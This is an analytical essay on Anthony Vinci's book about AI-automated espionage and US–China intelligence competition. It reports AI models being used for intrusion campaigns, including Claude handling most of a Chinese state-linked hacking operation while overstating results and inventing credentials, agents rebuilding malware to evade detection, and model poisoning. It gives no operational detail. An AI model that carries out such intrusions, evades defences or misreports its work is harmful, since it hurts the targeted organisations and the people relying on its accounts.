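# Anthony Vinci on the US–China competition in AI-enabled espionage

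## Anthony Vinci and the idea of a fourth intelligence revolution

Anthony Vinci is an American former intelligence officer who now runs an AI company. Vinci's book *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*, which Henry Holt published in October 2025, argues that artificial intelligence is automating espionage and that China is well placed to gain from it. The title refers to three earlier upheavals in American intelligence, the first in the Second World War.

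The argument draws on Vinci's career. Vinci began as a case officer, recruiting foreigners to hand over secrets. In *New Frontiers in Intelligence* (2025), a panel discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Vinci described that job as being "a paid criminal" for the US government. Officers who had learned the trade in the Cold War trained Vinci, who then went to Iraq and found that hunting insurgents in a war zone was entirely different work. After running a technology company, Vinci returned to government as the first chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery. Robert Cardillo, the agency's director, wanted someone to unsettle it. At the time NGA employed fewer than ten data scientists and was losing about a quarter of them a year; Vinci proposed hiring eighty-five. Cardillo told the CFR audience that some staff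 pictured Vinci with a dark cloak and a scythe, coming to get rid of all the humans.

While at NGA, Vinci also joined the early leadership of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. On From the Crows' Nest, a podcast about electronic warfare, Vinci recalled being the third member of Maven's executive team and said that Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, deserved a lot of the credit. Defence researchers had worked on AI for decades, but Vinci found the plan to field a working system within a year "kind of actually crazy".

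*Anthony Vinci*, a profile from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists two later jobs in finance, one at the hedge fund Bridgewater, and a fellowship at CNAS. Vinci is now chief executive of Vico, which builds AI to automate intelligence analysis for clients in finance and national security. Vinci told Kalb (2025) in *Q&A with Anthony Vinci* that Vico does what they had tried to do at NGA before the technology was ready. Vinci therefore knows the subject at first hand and also sells the kind of product whose rise the book predicts.

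### Four revolutions

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle of collecting information, processing it, analysing it and passing the result to a decision-maker. Cardillo, who joined the trade in 1983, told the CFR panel how the cycle worked then. A person with a top-secret clearance asked a question, a top-secret satellite took a picture, an analyst studied it, and the answer went back to that one person. Machines did much of the collecting, but interpretation was left to people. Vinci's central claim is that AI can collect, analyse and deliver intelligence, so no step of the cycle is reserved for people by default.

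In Vinci's history, each revolution starts when existing arrangements cannot handle a new enemy. The first came during the Second World War, when President Roosevelt and William Donovan created the Office of Strategic Services (OSS). It was the first American agency to combine secret operations with research and analysis, and to report to the president as well as to generals. The government closed it as soon as the war ended. The second revolution was a response to the Soviet Union and the KGB. From 1947 the United States built permanent, professional agencies, starting with the CIA and later adding the NSA and others. Vinci thinks this second system worked too well, because its officers became so good at compartmentalizing secrets that the CIA and the FBI hardly spoke to each other and failed to stop al-Qaeda. The third revolution, after September 2001, addressed this problem. Congress created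 a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies, and the "intelligence community" grew to include departments such as the Treasury.

China and AI drive the fourth intelligence revolution. Vinci said in One Decision's *Why AI Is Making Espionage Much More Dangerous* (2026) that it is the biggest of the four because no earlier US adversary had an economy so close in size to that of the United States, and few technologies, if any, have brought as much change as AI will.

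Vinci thinks the fourth revolution differs from the earlier ones in scope, since governments now compete over economics, science and even genetic data, while most American intelligence work still concerns politics and armies. It also differs in automation, which the rest of this section examines, and in its targets. Spies used to go after officials and soldiers, but Vinci argues that they now collect health and financial records on entire populations and aim information operations (organised attempts to change what people believe or do) at ordinary voters. He told Kalb that the front line has moved from places like East Germany to the mobile phone. In the book, he therefore asks companies and citizens to take part in intelligence and in defence against it. According to Hudson Institute's summary of its book event, *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution* (2025), he thinks this is the only way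 America can overcome the threat.

Vinci's scheme is neat, and it is a history of American institutions more than of espionage in general. Historians can date each of the first three revolutions by the new agencies or offices it produced, but Vinci identifies the fourth mainly by its causes, which makes it partly a forecast.

### Machines spying on machines

Vinci made this forecast before the book, in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs", which argued that machines will spy on machines. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, invited Vinci and Cardillo to discuss the idea, it explained that machines would no longer be only tools for collection and analysis, but would also consume intelligence, make decisions and be targets of spying.

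The last of these is the least familiar. If an army relies on an algorithm to interpret its sensor data, an adversary has a reason to find out how the algorithm works and what would fool it. In the essay, Vinci gives the example of one AI system feeding false data to another, which detects the deception. Neither step needs a person, and a person might be too slow for either. Vinci compared this to high-speed trading, where programs respond to one another faster than any trader can follow.

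Vinci extended the financial comparison when he told Kalb that hedge funds began using machines to read and analyse market information in the 1980s, and that a fund can hardly compete today without doing so because its rivals do. The comparison seems right about competitive pressure, but it is a weaker guide to how much judgement agencies can hand over to machines. A trading program's gains and losses are known within moments, whereas an analyst who estimates whether a foreign leader means to start a war may wait years for the answer, or never get one, and so has much less evidence for correcting the machine.

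In 2020 Vinci thought machines were unlikely to match human creativity soon, but by November 2025 Vinci's view had changed. An audience member at the CFR event asked how agencies should train analysts to keep using their intuition when a tool can automate parts of the work. Rebecca Weiner, who heads intelligence and counterterrorism at the New York police, doubted that AI would begin to displace analysts' judgement within a year or two, "or maybe five". Cardillo proposed that machines answer what, where and when, while people answer why and what next. Vinci admitted once holding much the same view, but said of the technology, "I do see it as being creative now". On this account, analysts will learn analysis as children still learn long division despite having calculators, as a grounding for other work, such as explaining to a president what is going on.

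On From the Crows' Nest, Vinci predicted that AI would touch more than 90% of all intelligence in under five years, and that a big majority of it would probably involve one AI system collecting on or analysing another. Vinci added that their estimate while writing the book had still been five years. The 90% prediction is easier to meet than it sounds, because AI "touches" a report even if it only translated one intercepted message that an analyst then spent a week on. By that standard, the agencies may meet it early. In Kalb's interview, Vinci cited a speech in which NGA's director said the agency already publishes reports that "no human hands have touched". That is a much stronger condition, but it covers only some of one agency's output. The prediction about AI systems spying on each other is bolder and harder to check.

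### The Anthropic case

Vinci's favourite piece of evidence is a report that the AI company Anthropic published six days after the CFR panel, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It described how a group had used Anthropic's model Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Vinci told the podcast that AI had automated 80 to 90% of the campaign, which he called "incredible".

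The figure comes from Anthropic and covers tactical work, meaning the individual steps of finding a way in, moving through a network and sorting what was there. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. People did an estimated 10 to 20% of the work, which consisted of choosing the targets, approving the move from reconnaissance to attack, and deciding what to steal. In its shorter account of the case, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, the model was active for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of human attention.

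The most telling detail for Vinci's argument may be that the model then sorted the stolen material by its likely intelligence value. Junior analysts would once have done this work, which belongs to the processing and analysis steps of the intelligence cycle.

Claude also often overstated its results, made up login details that did not work, and presented public facts as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Later in the same podcast, Vinci responds to concerns about such errors by saying that human agencies have moles and make mistakes too. That is partly fair, but an agency that must verify every finding has saved less labour than "80 to 90%" suggests.

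Critics outside the company objected instead that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as file fingerprints and network addresses. Security firms that expose a hacking group normally publish these so that others can look for the same intruder and check the story. Without them, readers had to take the attribution to China and the percentage on trust from a company that could see only what happened on its own model. A day after publishing its summary, Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands in all, often several per second.

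### The evidence from 2026

A year later those doubts matter less, because several other organisations have reported similar operations. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike described a campaign by a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. According to its report *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group combined ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing network security, with the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model. Anthropic's case had involved about 30 organisations. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, reports that Vapor Panda's campaign involved more than 200 in 14 countries in 11 days, including government agencies in Latin America, the Middle East and Europe.

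It is less clear how many of those attempts succeeded. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives the number of compromised targets as 140. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) counts nine where the attackers got far enough to plant malicious software. The two probably use different thresholds for a break-in, and the lower count is the safer measure of lasting access.

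Later evidence from Anthropic points the same way. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the proportion can't be generalised to all hacking. In the most detailed espionage case, a Russian group whose targets included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its software and, when they did, rebuild the software until it went undetected. The agents were probing another program's defences and adapting to them, and people intervened mainly to adjust the instructions. Of all the published cases, this is the closest to the contest Vinci imagined in 2020. In the others,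 AI systems spy on human organisations, which is a large change but a different one.

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. By mid-November it had seen one. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that watched for security fixes in widely used software, identified the flaw each fix repaired, and attacked without a person involved at any stage. Google named no state, and the victims appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites. This looks more like opportunism than espionage, since a system can attack wherever it finds a given flaw without any direction about what a government wants to find out. Google separately reported that a China-linked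 group was building an automated framework, likely for espionage.

In the latest and more restrained official warning, on 5 December 2026, the FBI said hackers were using autonomous AI against governments and critical infrastructure. The Hacker News reports that people still chose the targets and oversaw the operations in the campaigns documented so far. The US cybersecurity agency CISA finds that such tools change the pace of attacks but leave the techniques largely unchanged. Vinci's forecast about collection by hacking has therefore held up well, and sooner than most people expected. There is much less public evidence about the analysis step, because agencies do not publish how they reach their judgements.

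### Whether human sources still matter

Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, spent the Cold War collecting secrets from human sources. As co-host of the *One Decision* episode, Dearlove accepted the idea of a fourth revolution but suggested that it still leaves an important space for such sources. An officer who can talk directly to the person planning a technical attack, or building the system behind it, Dearlove reasoned, understands the operation from the inside.

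Vinci agreed, and added that human sources may become the most valuable kind because they offer a way around the technology. An agency that faces an automated adversary can recruit the engineer who built the automation to learn how it works or, in a covert operation, to have it altered. Dearlove wondered whether face-to-face contact was finished all the same, but Vinci thought it might become more important. Once anyone can fake a voice or a message, people may trust only those they meet in person, and agencies would need many more case officers who speak the language and know the culture. Vinci thinks the old methods of running an agent, with "a dinner tab and chalk", are pretty much over.

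This is a little hard to reconcile with Vinci's statement on *From the Crows' Nest* that "collection will be automated". They are consistent only if the 90% forecast means that AI assists nearly everything, which is the weaker reading. But the hacking cases give Dearlove's point some support that neither he nor Vinci mentioned. In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic exposed, a few people decided whom to attack and what to take. Their reasons were probably not in the software, so an agency that wanted to know what Beijing was looking for would have had to ask one of them.

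## China's claimed advantages in data, surveillance and control over companies

AI would automate espionage for any country that used it, so the technology alone gives no reason to expect China to gain more than the United States. Vinci's reason has to do with reading. Agencies have long been able to collect more than their staff could get through, and a country that gathered everything mostly got a bigger backlog. But AI can do in seconds what takes one person all day, Vinci said on From the Crows' Nest. Without the backlog, the country that collects most should gain most. Vinci's case that this country is China has three premises:

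1. China collects data on everyone, at home and abroad.
2. The Communist Party can make Chinese companies help.
3. China is extending its surveillance systems to the rest of the world.

### Premise 1: China collects everything

According to Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026), which summarises a podcast interview, Vinci says China follows a surveillance model, in which an agency gathers all the information it can, including information about its own citizens, and sifts it afterwards. He says the United States, where agencies are wary of invading citizens' privacy, follows a reconnaissance model, in which an agency collects only what answers a stated question.

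Vinci illustrates the difference with an old story about collecting sand from a beach. The Americans study the sand from a billion-dollar satellite. The Russians land commandos from a submarine at night to fetch a cupful. The Chinese send a thousand tourists, who lie on the beach, fly home and wring out their towels for the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. The MSS ends up with the most sand. Vinci admits the story is "a little loose".

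Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, thinks the "grains of sand" image of Chinese espionage is wrong, not just loose. Axios' *New book unveils China's formidable spy agencies* (2020) credits him with a leading role in debunking it. In *A Guide to Chinese Intelligence Operations* (2015), Mattis traced the image to the 1980s, when the FBI noticed large numbers of Chinese nationals gathering seemingly random information without much direction. The Chinese government approached many of them only after they returned home. The image lumps these people together with trained spies, police and technology buyers, whereas Mattis found several professional systems working side by side. He also said that national security information "is not a public beach". This matters for Vinci's conclusion too, because reading the collected material faster helps only if it contains the answer.

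Mattis told a congressional commission in *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States* (2016) that Chinese intelligence doctrine puts questions ahead of collection. Qian Xuesen, a US-trained rocket scientist who helped to organise China's collection of foreign science, defined intelligence as the knowledge needed to solve a specific problem, gathered for a specific requirement. His definition is widely used in China. It is very close to what Vinci calls the reconnaissance model, whereas one would expect a doctrine based on the surveillance model to put collection first.

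Two other specialists, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, disagree with Mattis. In a 2021 report for CSET, they argue that Chinese officials do not naturally separate intelligence from information, because the word *qingbao* covers both. Mattis had already called this view a basic mistake. The title of the Chinese article from which he took Qian's definition contains both *qingbao* and *xinxi*, the ordinary word for information, so at least some Chinese writers distinguish between the two.

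The known spy cases also look conventional. In two of them, Chinese intelligence invested in one person for the long term. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a translator for the US government, reported to Chinese intelligence for almost forty years before his arrest in 1985, and may have earned more than $1 million. Chinese officers spotted Glenn Duffie Shriver, a recent American graduate, through an essay contest and paid him $70,000 for trying to join the State Department and then the CIA.

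The sand story can also do harm. Matthew Brazil, who wrote a book on Chinese espionage with Mattis, argues in *A Better Debate is Needed about Beijing's Espionage* (2020) that the story encourages the belief that Beijing uses tens of thousands of ordinary Chinese people as spies. Michael Feinberg, a former supervisor of FBI espionage cases, described one result of such suspicion in *Yaqiu Wang on Surveillance, Censorship, and Emerging Technologies in the PRC* (2026), a conversation with the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang. He said American officials so distrusted a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology that the scientist eventually moved to China and developed its space programme. Feinberg did not name the scientist, but the description fits Qian.

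Mattis does not dispute the scale of Chinese collection, which "almost certainly dwarfs" that of other modern states. Mattis's account of policing inside China also fits the surveillance model well. *Beyond Spy vs. Spy* (2012) describes the Golden Shield project, which linked police databases with records from hotels, phone companies and other businesses. The system could automatically send local police a task when a person of interest turned up in their district. Mattis added that so much information might prove hard to manage, a limit Vinci expects AI to remove. The surveillance model seems right for how China watches its own people, and perhaps for some of its hacking, but it describes China's case officers poorly.

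People often confuse Vinci's argument with the claim that mass surveillance gives China more data for training AI. Feinberg put this claim to Wang, who called it "absolutely true". The security technologist Bruce Schneier had argued against it in a 2019 essay with James Waldo, *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies*. They wrote that training data has to be relevant and varied, and that better algorithms often matter more than the amount of data. A face-recognition system trained only on white men will struggle with everyone else, however many images it is trained on. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trained on an enormous number of human games before it beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor a year later, AlphaZero, used none and learned by playing against itself.

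Events since have mostly supported Schneier and Waldo on data. Vinci told One Decision that even Chinese models learn mainly from Western information, and that DeepSeek's makers drew on ChatGPT. Footage from Chinese street cameras does little to help a model write software. The essay's description of companies freely publishing their algorithms is less accurate now, since the leading ones keep many of their methods to themselves. But Vinci could accept everything Schneier and Waldo say about training, because a spy agency wants a foreign ministry's phone records in order to read them, whether or not they would improve a model.

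### Premise 2: companies have to help

Vinci argues that the Party can direct companies, and so can use them to compete with America in ways that Washington cannot. The usual evidence is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. In congressional testimony, the Washington think tank FDD (2024) stressed that the law requires "all organizations and citizens" to work with state intelligence and keep its operations secret. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 also requires network operators to give the police technical support. In *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), Joseph Lin, who runs the technology company Twenty, adds the National Security Law of 2015, which imposes further duties of assistance, and the Data Security Law of 2021, which creates a category of "core national data".

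Lawyers and companies dispute how far the 2017 duty to cooperate reaches. FDD takes it to mean "unequivocal allegiance". Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, has long said that no Chinese law obliges it to build back doors into its products. On that narrower reading, a general duty to cooperate does not entitle intelligence officers to demand whatever they want. This reading would carry more weight if companies could test it in court, but Wang points out that the government controls the courts and that people who sue it risk harassment or prison. A firm that complied would also have to keep it secret, so outsiders can't tell how often agencies make such demands.

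Some of the best-documented cooperation with the Chinese state looks more like a market than a chain of command. Lin cites American prosecutions from 2025 involving another group and i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. Some of the hackers worked both on state orders and on their own initiative, and sold the results to several government customers. Lin therefore advises the United States to think of an ecosystem rather than a single actor. Mattis describes something similar in economic espionage, where state support rewards people who bring secrets home, so the state does not need to order the theft. Jin Hanjuan, a Motorola employee, tried to leave the United States with company secrets worth several hundred million dollars, either to start a business or to gain standing at a Chinese telecoms firm.

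Vinci also cites reports that China has 100,000 people collecting open-source information on science and technology. The earliest traceable version of this figure is in the CSET report by Hannas, a former CIA officer, and Chang, which counts "some 100,000" workers, including analysts and field operatives as well as collectors. The Wall Street Journal article that CSET summarises in *Rise of Open-Source Intelligence Tests U.S. Spies* (2022) described them all as analysts. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Hannas (2023) put the staff at more than 100,000 professionals. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as saying that this was "by their admission", meaning China's, but the written testimony gives no source. His later *Testimony before the Senate Small Business and Entrepreneurship Committee* cites only the CSET report. The figure could easily be about right, but it rests on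 one team's reading of Chinese documents, and Vinci's "collectors" include people who do other jobs.

Much of this work is also closer to a research library's than to a spy agency's. Mattis describes a national institute that catalogues foreign publications and prepares briefings for Chinese researchers, all of it legal. Some insiders claim the system cuts the cost of research by 40 to 50% and the time by 60 to 70%. But AI may shrink this advantage, so Vinci's point about reading works against China here. If machines can read the world's scientific papers, 100,000 trained readers become less valuable, and the country that never hired them has the most to gain.

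The most careful evidence on how the Chinese state and its AI companies help each other comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). In it, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied whether facial-recognition firms that get government data go on to make more commercial products. They identified nearly all of China's facial-recognition firms, matched them to government contracts and counted their new software in an official register, using a neural network to separate commercial products from those for government.

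A police contract brings a firm money and connections as well as data, so Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with one another to separate out the effect of data. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more high-resolution cameras than the median prefecture, and data-scarce if they had bought fewer. Firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than firms with data-scarce ones, a difference that did not exist before the contracts. Output of government software rose too, so the police work had not simply crowded out the firms' other work. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang attributes this to firms being able to use the same algorithm for government and commercial customers.

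This study is good evidence that Chinese surveillance effectively subsidizes a Chinese industry, but it supports Vinci less directly than it seems to. The police gave data to the companies, whereas Vinci is concerned about companies passing data to the state. The main result counts products and does not measure their quality. Video of faces is also more useful for facial recognition than for most other AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), which cites an earlier version of the study, found that in other sectors institutional and technical obstacles still hindered data sharing between government and companies.

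### Premise 3: China exports its surveillance

Vinci said on One Decision that China has built a "dystopian surveillance society" and is now exporting it through Huawei, TikTok and the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign. He expects educational technology and video games to follow, since Chinese owners hold large stakes in both.

Vinci claims that China will put Huawei equipment everywhere, collect as widely as possible and sort the results at home. China does export such equipment widely. Wang said that dozens of countries import Chinese surveillance equipment, often as part of "smart city" projects, and Feinberg added that competitors cannot match the prices. The claim that Beijing reads what passes through the equipment is an inference from what the technology and the law would allow. FDD likewise describes a possibility when it calls data on such networks "perpetually vulnerable" to state intervention.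 Vinci gave no example in either interview of China using Huawei equipment this way. A government may still be right to refuse the equipment, because it would have trouble finding a back door and would pay heavily to replace a phone network. But that risk does not show how much China has actually collected.

In the same episode, released on 15 January 2026, Vinci described TikTok as owned and still controlled by China. That is now out of date for the American business, which its Chinese parent, ByteDance, moved a week later into a joint venture led by Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the business and still runs the app in most other countries. Vinci says TikTok sent Americans' data, including children's, to China, but he worries at least as much about the power to shape what users see. Anyone who controls the feed has that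 power. Vinci's argument in the interview was about what ownership makes possible, which leaves open whether Beijing used that power on Americans.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US authorities link to the Chinese state, broke into several major telecoms companies, and Canada later reported a likely intrusion by the same group. Vinci told One Decision that this gave China access to all Americans' telecommunications information, "All of it." According to Small Wars Journal's summary of his other interview, the hackers "collected data from the cell phones of nearly every American".

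The official findings that Lin reports are narrower. According to US authorities, the hackers sought call records, selected communications and other valuable information. Call records show who called whom, when and from where. A phone company holds them for all its customers, so the hackers may well have been able to reach the records of most of the population. Having access to those records falls short of copying them, and even further short of collecting data from the phones themselves. The word "selected" also fits poorly with the surveillance model, because it suggests that the hackers chose their targets, at least when listening in.

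Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence for the premise about exported infrastructure than Vinci suggests. Lin says Chinese hackers have become adept at exploiting ordinary weaknesses in network devices and old administrative systems, which would exist whoever made the equipment. China can also buy much of what it might otherwise steal. American companies already collect information about American soldiers and veterans that would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and Lin points to research showing that data brokers sell it.

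### The weaknesses of an authoritarian collector

Vinci does not think China has all the advantages. Vinci told One Decision that if Beijing centralises all its information, an adversary who breaks into the system can release it. This is plausible, although China may be less centralised than Vinci assumes. Wang said that cities and even companies run their own versions of the social credit system, which outsiders often imagine as one national score. Mattis described civilian agencies that answer to competing lines of authority. If the data is scattered among them, a thief would get less from any one break-in, but Chinese analysts would also have more trouble combining it.

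Vinci also thinks censorship is a burden on Chinese AI. Developers can stop a model from discussing the Tiananmen massacre, but doing so is expensive, and they cannot yet remove the general outlook the model absorbed from Western text. This matters for public chatbots but seems less of a handicap for espionage, since nobody has to censor a model that sorts stolen files inside the MSS.

Vinci also argues that open societies can correct falsehoods in public. Users of Reddit or X can point out that a story is fake, but the Chinese government does not trust its people to do this, so it has to counter fake stories itself.

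The same freedom to object may give democracies better information about their own systems. Some of Wang's friends and relatives in China got around the health code, the app that controlled movement during the pandemic, and visited shops and cities that were off limits to them. They told Wang how, but they couldn't say so publicly, and no Chinese newspaper could report that the system had failed. Wang concludes that the government loses critical information about how well its surveillance works. An essay that Vandenbroeck republished similarly argues that errors in machine-learning data are harder to correct where people can't talk about them, even though the technology seems ideal for a ruler who wants to know what people think without holding elections. Bias is more visible in a democracy, so citizens can do something about it.

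This argument is reasoning backed by anecdote, and it applies mainly to what China knows about its own people. Stolen American call records, for example, are as accurate as the originals. In foreign intelligence, problems are more likely to arise later, when officials have to tell their leaders what the material means. Mattis warned in 2012 that security services with a domestic focus tend to reinforce the leadership's worst fears about its adversaries, particularly the United States. Using AI to read the material faster does not solve that problem unless the people who run the systems are willing to report unwelcome results.

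## What Vinci says the United States should do

Ken Miller, the host of From the Crows' Nest, asked Vinci what three things they would do as head of state. Vinci would move intelligence work towards economics, science and technology, have AI do most of it, and bring in companies, non-profits and ordinary citizens.

Vinci does not want to copy Beijing, and neither does Robert Cardillo, who hired him at NGA. Cardillo told the CFR audience that when people warned of China overtaking the United States, he replied that he had "no interest in out-China-ing China". He wanted to "out-America China" by betting more on private industry, under proper oversight. That is a useful standard for judging Vinci's programme, parts of which come close to things Americans criticise China for.

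### More intelligence on economies and science

Vinci says about 90% of American intelligence work concerns politics and armies, which sounds like a rough guess. Vinci wants the United States to prioritize economic and scientific intelligence and give it many more people and much more money. One of Vinci's examples is BGI Genomics, a Chinese company that Vinci says is collecting people's DNA.

On One Decision, Vinci argued that intelligence has to follow the competition wherever it goes, and that its best use is to keep a country out of war. Good information matters even more with economic weapons, which Vinci calls "grenades and not bullets" because they also hurt the country that uses them. If Washington bans chip exports, China may develop its own chips faster, leaving Washington with no leverage. A president weighing a ban would want to know how far Chinese chipmakers have progressed,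 which a satellite photograph of the factory won't show.

Vinci proposes a National Economic Defense Center to organise this work. According to FedScoop's *Does the US need an economic threat monitoring center?*, Vinci first described it at a Hudson Institute event after leaving NGA. The centre would pool the skills and legal powers of many agencies to watch for cyberespionage, theft of intellectual property and "cheating" by state-backed companies. Vinci based the idea partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the government created after September 2001 to combine what separate agencies knew. Vinci said the government's economic intelligence was "not even in the same league as tiny hedge funds".

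*Strategic Economics* (Etzel, Bassler and colleagues, 2024), which Vinci co-wrote with seven others, was less committed to a new institution and suggested that closer coordination between existing offices might be enough. But Vinci proposes the centre again in his book. In *From OSS to AI*, a review of the book that is favourable overall, Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's general counsel from 2015 to 2020, quotes the centre's purpose as being to "coordinate all governmental economic intelligence".

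Vinci seems right that there is a gap. No department has an integrated picture of what adversaries are doing economically, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The Director of National Intelligence opened an office for economic security in 2023, but it lacks the staff and resources to produce that picture. Congress could get much of what Vinci wants by funding that office properly, without creating a new centre.

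The comparison with counterterrorism is also weak because agencies that share information about a bomb plot all want to stop it, whereas one department may want to sell to a Chinese company and another to sanction it. A centre can give both departments the same facts, but it can't settle their disagreement. Gerstell similarly complains that the book calls China an "existential threat" but pays little attention to its role as an indispensable trading partner.

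### Who may see a stolen battery recipe

At the Hudson event, audience members worried that conflicts of interest could arise if the government worked closely with companies on economic intelligence. For years, American policy has tried to maintain a related distinction, under which the government may collect economic intelligence for its own decisions but may not steal secrets to help American companies compete.

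Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, recounts the history of the US ban on commercial espionage in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (2025). In 2014 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which banned spying to give American companies a commercial advantage. In 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that condemned cyberespionage for commercial advantage, and the G20 countries followed. President Biden repeated the American ban in a 2022 executive order on signals intelligence (intercepted communications and data). Baker says China never came close to stopping, and that neither China nor the G20 has renewed the 2015 pledge.

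Suppose the NSA breaks into a Chinese battery maker's network and finds the production method that makes its batteries so cheap. The NSA may tell the Treasury, which could use the information to judge whether sanctions would hurt the company. It may not give the method to an American rival to copy. But the rule depends on the purpose of sharing, so the NSA could warn the rival if the files showed that the Chinese company had hacked it. It could also act on evidence that the Chinese company had won a contract through bribery.

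Other cases would be harder. Officials who have read the battery files might steer a subsidy to the American company best placed to catch up. The company would gain from the theft without seeing the files, and the officials could truthfully say they were making policy.

Vinci is best read as supporting economic intelligence for government use, including secrets that agencies steal, rather than an end to the ban. When Vinci says who should receive the information, the recipients are in government. On One Decision, Vinci named the president, generals and other decision-makers, and the centre Vinci described at Hudson had a defensive job. Keen On America's *The Vinci Code*, the podcaster Andrew Keen's summary of an interview with Vinci, can give the impression that Vinci wants to drop the ban, because it says that America will need to develop "capabilities in economic espionage".

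Baker would go further and let some companies have the secrets. He argues that no other country has sworn off commercial espionage, and that even American allies such as France and Israel are regularly accused of it. The traditional objection, which he heard from government lawyers in the early 1990s, is that an agency would have to choose which company to help. Baker would start with industries that China has targeted and require companies to get security clearances, submit to cybersecurity audits and limit foreign investment. He also sees a risk of corruption. He suspects, though he admits he may be wrong, that Chinese military hackers lost their leading role because their generals were selling stolen secrets to the highest bidder.

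Baker's best argument, that only the customer knows which secret matters, is also a problem for Vinci's more cautious version. Baker recalls that before the first invasion of Iraq, intelligence agencies briefed a general on leaders, social tensions and enemy forces. The general was about to send heavy tanks into the desert, and said all he needed to know was "how deep the sand is". In the battery case, an engineer at the American rival probably can tell which step of the process saves the money, but a Treasury official probably can't. According to Gerstell, Vinci accepts that spy agencies may lack the expertise to understand science outside weapons. Etzel and colleagues suggest an advisory group of industry experts, which would help, but an expert who went back to work at a battery company would still know what was in the files.

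### Letting AI do 90% of the work

Vinci told From the Crows' Nest that agencies should aim to have AI do 90% of intelligence within a few years. This goal is bolder than Vinci's forecast in the same interview, which was only that AI would be "touching" that much. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of NatSec Matters' *AI Spies, Economic Espionage and the New Forces Reshaping Global Intelligence* (2025), Vinci wants agencies "to go all in". People would mainly do quality control, with senior analysts checking the AI's work as they now check junior analysts' work.

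This is hard to reconcile with Vinci's statement in Audible's *BONUS Saving Democracy* that AI has to do the analysis itself, "And it never comes to a person." Perhaps Vinci has different tasks in mind. An automated cyberattack may leave no time for review, while a report on a foreign leader's intentions can wait an hour for someone to read it. An agency would need to decide which tasks can wait for human review, and that decision matters more than the 90%.

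Vinci responds to the worry that AI makes mistakes by pointing out that people err too and agencies have moles. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it would be better with error rates for both people and AI. Vinci also overlooks a difference in how the errors spread. While a tired analyst gets one report wrong, a model with a blind spot may make the same mistake in every report it writes that day, and a reader may take the agreement between reports as confirmation.

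An adversary might also cause the mistake. On the Audible podcast, Vinci cites Anthropic research that found 250 documents are enough to poison a large language model. He raises this as a danger to the public, but a poisoned model could also compromise work throughout an agency that relied on it.

Senior review would catch some of this. But a senior analyst who checks a junior's report usually knows the junior's weaknesses, can ask how they reached a conclusion, and has a manageable number of reports to read. If AI writes a thousand reports a day, senior analysts can either check a sample or fall behind. Agencies also have to train new senior analysts. Vinci would have agencies keep teaching people analysis, so they would have to pay juniors to practise work that machines already did.

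In November 2025, Rebecca Weiner drew on the New York police's daily work to explain why she doubted that AI would soon replace analysts' judgement. On election day that month, her department dealt with hoax threats accompanied by sophisticated-looking fake ISIS propaganda. Her staff recognised it as fake because it contained al-Qaeda material, which no ISIS magazine would print. A current model might well notice that too. Weiner's stronger example was judging whether a particular person intends to carry out an attack, where the evidence is thin and a mistake either way is serious. She was hopeful that AI could help sift through the volume of material.

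Cardillo preferred to pair people with machines, and pointed out that a chess master with a computer used to beat either one alone. That was true for some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Today's chess programs gain little from a human partner, so the example now supports Vinci's view more than Cardillo's. However, chess, like trading, has much clearer results than intelligence analysis.

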